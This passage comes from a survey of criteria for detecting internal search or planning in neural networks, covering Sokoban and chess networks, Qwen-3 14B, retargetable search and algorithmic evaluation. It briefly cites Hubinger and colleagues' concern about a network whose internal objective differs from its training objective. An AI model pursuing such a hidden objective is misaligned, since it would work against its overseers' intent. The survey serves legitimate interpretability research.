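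If a system searches, extra computation should help most on hard cases, whereas rereading a stored table would not improve its answers. In value iteration on the six-node graph, for example, the first sweep establishes only that D is one step from G. That is enough to choose a move at D, but not to choose between A and B at S. A second sweep gives B a distance of 2, which settles the choice at S and changes nothing at D.

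However, extra steps also help many procedures that don't search. A program that calculates a square root by repeatedly improving one estimate needs more steps when its first estimate is worse, but it never considers alternatives. Predicting which cases are hard is also difficult. A researcher who had measured the difficulty of Sokoban levels by how much effort A* needs to solve them might have missed the benefit of extra time.

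This test is hard to apply to a single pass through a transformer, whose depth is fixed. If a language model writes more text before it answers, any search might take place in the text and not in the activations.

A searching system should also perform well on new layouts. This requirement excludes a lookup table that covers only familiar cases, but not good rules of thumb. Chapman's Blockhead, for example, would pass without predicting anything. The test is more informative when common shortcuts fail on the new cases, as in the balanced graphs of Saparov and colleagues.

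Finally, a new goal should lead to new behaviour. Suppose we keep the six-node graph and the starting point S but change the goal from G to C. Value iteration now starts with a distance of 0 at C and chooses A as the first step. A universal plan for reaching G would still go to B, which doesn't lead to C, so someone would have to prepare another plan.

### What biologists count as search

Behavioural biologists have also tried to define search without tying it to a particular algorithm. *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search* (Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues, 2012) reports on a group discussion that failed to produce a one-sentence definition. The group instead agreed on four components: a goal, uncertainty about where the goal is, changes of position that help to find it, and often a rule for when to stop.

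"Position" can mean something other than a place, such as the time of day at which an animal looks for food or the memory a person is attending to. Changes in position must be adapted to finding the goal, so wind that deposits sand behind a dune isn't searching. A stopping rule is optional because a bacterium that follows a chemical to its source may keep moving back and forth around it.

Requiring uncertainty excludes walking straight to a visible target. Hutchinson and colleagues also contrast leafing through a book for a passage with looking it up in the index. They compare the index to a lookup table that a programmer builds to avoid searching repeatedly. They think a mechanical thermostat might not count as search either, because it lacks uncertainty.

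They also expected search to take several steps, with information from earlier steps affecting later choices. In the "secretary problem", for example, someone interviews candidates one at a time and must decide after each whether to accept that candidate or continue. The quality of earlier candidates affects when to stop. This standard excludes choosing among options in a single step, as a classifier does when it scores every label once and picks the highest.

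This is harder to apply to the inside of a network. A chess network also scores all its moves at the end of one pass, but its layers may first have worked through a continuation step by step. Hutchinson and colleagues had a similar difficulty with ants that return straight to their nests by keeping track of their outward route. This doesn't look like search, but the ants' calculation is only approximate, and they often need a backup search near the nest. The group concluded that recognizing search may require knowledge of the mechanism, so researchers may still have to look inside the network even if they use a functional definition.

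The definition also takes the goal to be whatever natural selection adapted the behaviour to achieve, regardless of what the animal represents. If training replaces natural selection in the definition, every network trained to play chess has the goal of playing well. That is adequate for deciding whether a network searches, but it doesn't help with the problem that concerned Hubinger and colleagues, where a network's internal objective differs from the one used in training.

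### A search that accepts new goals

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), johnswentworth defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. Such a process is retargetable by definition, though it doesn't have to solve every possible problem.

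The post argues that search can rule out many plans without listing them, in response to readers who pictured it as generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't usually compare complete plans. They might first look for a free hour, then choose a shop near their previous appointment, and finally move the trip to the end of the day so that frozen food doesn't melt. Each step rules out many plans. Even A* finds routes from Los Angeles to places on the way to Seattle, such as Sacramento, instead of comparing complete routes.

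These intermediate places are also why johnswentworth expects training to produce retargetable search. Getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento is itself a route-finding problem, so a system that can change its goal can use one procedure for the whole journey and for each part of it. johnswentworth adds that training favours compact solutions, and that one reusable procedure takes up less space than many specialized ones.

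Efficient search needs heuristics, but these need not be specific to one goal. One way to produce heuristics for many problems is to ignore some of the constraints. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the straight-line distance to an exit is a useful estimate of the real route's length, and the same method gives an estimate for any exit. Many heuristics similarly depend more on the environment than on the goal. Finding a free hour first, for example, helps a busy person plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema.

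Commenters questioned both the prediction and the definition. Ivan Vendrov argued that common training methods favour small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short programs. Vendrov also thought that the advantage of reusing a procedure applies to recurrent networks but not to ordinary transformers. Still, after reading the post, Vendrov thought it more likely than before that trained networks contain something like A*.

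Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition includes calculations that few people would call search. For example, the standard formula for fitting a line or plane to data is

$$x = (A^\top A)^{-1} A^\top b.$$

The closed-form least-squares formula works for any data $A$ and $b$ for which the inverse exists. It gives the coefficients with the smallest squared error without proposing or comparing alternatives. Sourbut would reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals in some way, even if a good first proposal sometimes makes a second one unnecessary.

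A sufficiently large table would also meet the definition. There are $2^{30}$ directed graphs on six labelled nodes if no node has an edge to itself, and 30 ways to choose a start and a different goal, so a table covering every combination would need about 32 billion entries. A small network that handled nearly all of these cases couldn't be storing the answers separately, but it might still be using a direct formula. Retargetability is therefore good evidence against memorization, but weaker evidence that a system compares alternatives.

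### Testing one algorithm against another

*Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research programme called AlgEval ("algorithmic evaluation"), which would replace the general question of whether a model searches with tests for named algorithms. Researchers would choose a task with several known methods, work out what each method would look like inside a model, and compare these predictions with the model's attention patterns and activations. They would also remove the parts that seem to matter and observe the effect. Over time, they would build a library of basic operations, such as copying an item or finding a duplicate, and study how models combine them.

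The paper's case study is about search, and finding a route through a graph suits the approach because breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm (the uniform-cost search described earlier) visit nodes in different orders. Eberle and colleagues also list possibilities in which a model does little or no search when it answers. In amortized inference, for instance, the model compresses solutions it has often needed into a function that gives an answer directly.

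Comparing algorithms partly guards against mappings that fit everything. If one mapping method matches a network equally well to breadth-first search, depth-first search and a lookup, a match with any one of them is weak evidence that the network runs that algorithm. But the comparison can favour an algorithm just because the mapping method handles it better. On the pairs puzzle, Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear mappings matched two algorithms well but stayed near 50% on a third, which simply stores the first object. They think the mapping was too small for that algorithm, since the network's activations do seem to contain the object.

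The list of candidate algorithms may also omit the correct one. For example, a researcher who compared only textbook algorithms would not have thought of path merging.

A recent experiment with AI agents shows how much the results can depend on what researchers first choose to probe for. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans, but withheld the results of Bush and colleagues. In the most successful system, agents chose their own directions and had to stay with them for a while. They recovered 75.8% of 11 findings on average, but did not discover that the network plans forward and backward at once. Other systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. According to Du and Chung, those systems chose unsuitable things to probe for early on, which hampered their later work.

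### Is search too confused an idea to look for?

One pessimistic view is that no definition of search will be useful for interpreting neural networks. Guessing at random and keeping the best results, gradient descent and binary search all count as search, but they have little in common. Random guessing produces many candidates, gradient descent adjusts a single one, and binary search repeatedly halves the full range of possibilities. A definition that includes all three requires little more than that a process start with some options, change them repeatedly and end with a choice.

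A network may also have to approximate long searches with rules of thumb because its depth is limited. There may then be no clear line between a search and a large collection of such rules. If a network's search has no consistent goal, finding the search would not give safety researchers what they were looking for.

People who hold this view suggest looking for individual steps instead, such as evaluating, comparing or eliminating options. These are easier to define, and researchers could follow how they develop and combine during training. Some of the best evidence about the Sokoban network is already about individual steps, such as how it chooses between two directions.

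Single steps of a search, such as comparing options, are too common to be evidence of search by themselves. An image classifier compares labels, and any network that outputs probabilities makes some comparison. In a search, the steps depend on each other. The system works out where an option leads, evaluates the result, and uses the evaluation to keep or drop the option. Researchers can test for these links without settling on a definition of search. They could change the predicted result of one option and check whether its evaluation changes, then change the evaluation and check whether the choice changes.

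### The criteria side by side

The table applies the published criteria to five systems. The lookup table stores one move for each state of a single graph with a fixed goal. Value iteration is the running program, which receives a graph and a goal. The chess network is the Leela policy network that Jenner and colleagues studied, run for a single pass without tree search. For Qwen-3 14B, the table covers only how it plans words within its activations. "Untested" means that the studies of that network did not test the criterion.

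Some entries require judgement. The Sokoban network meets Hubinger and colleagues' criterion only if the strengths of competing paths count as an explicit objective. For value iteration, several entries depend on whether a set of distances counts as a plan.

| Criterion | Lookup table | Value iteration | Sokoban network | Chess network | Qwen-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a model to produce or improve a policy (Sutton and Barto) | No | Yes | Partly: predicts the path of a box, not whole boards | Partly: some heads follow how pieces move | Untested |
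| Searches for options that score well on an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | Yes, if updating every state counts as searching | Disputed | Untested | Untested |
| Considers many plans and picks the best by predicted outcome (Taufeeque and colleagues) | No | Compares next steps, not whole plans | Partly: competing partial routes | Unclear: represents two lines in some positions | Untested |
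| Forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them (Bush and colleagues) | No | Yes, if distances count as a plan | Yes, with weaker evidence for evaluation | Partly: shown in selected puzzles | Forms and uses short plans; evaluation untested |
| Represents a later word that causes both itself and its preparation (Hanna and Ameisen) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes for "an" before a noun; little sign of it across a rhyming line |
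| Matches a complete search algorithm under paired interventions (Geiger and colleagues) | No, if mappings are restricted | Yes, by construction | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Varies position step by step to find an uncertain goal (Hutchinson and colleagues) | No | Unclear: has no current position | Probably, if revising a plan counts | Untested | Untested |
| Accepts a broad range of goals and returns a plan (johnswentworth) | No | Yes, for any goal in the graph | New target squares only; other goals untested | Untested | Adopts a swapped rhyme in about 40% of cases; other goals untested |
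| Gains from extra computation on harder cases | No | Yes | Yes, on medium-difficulty levels | Untested | Untested |
| Performs well on new problems | No | Yes | Yes: 99% of new levels | Yes | Partly: exact rhymes in about 60% of couplets |
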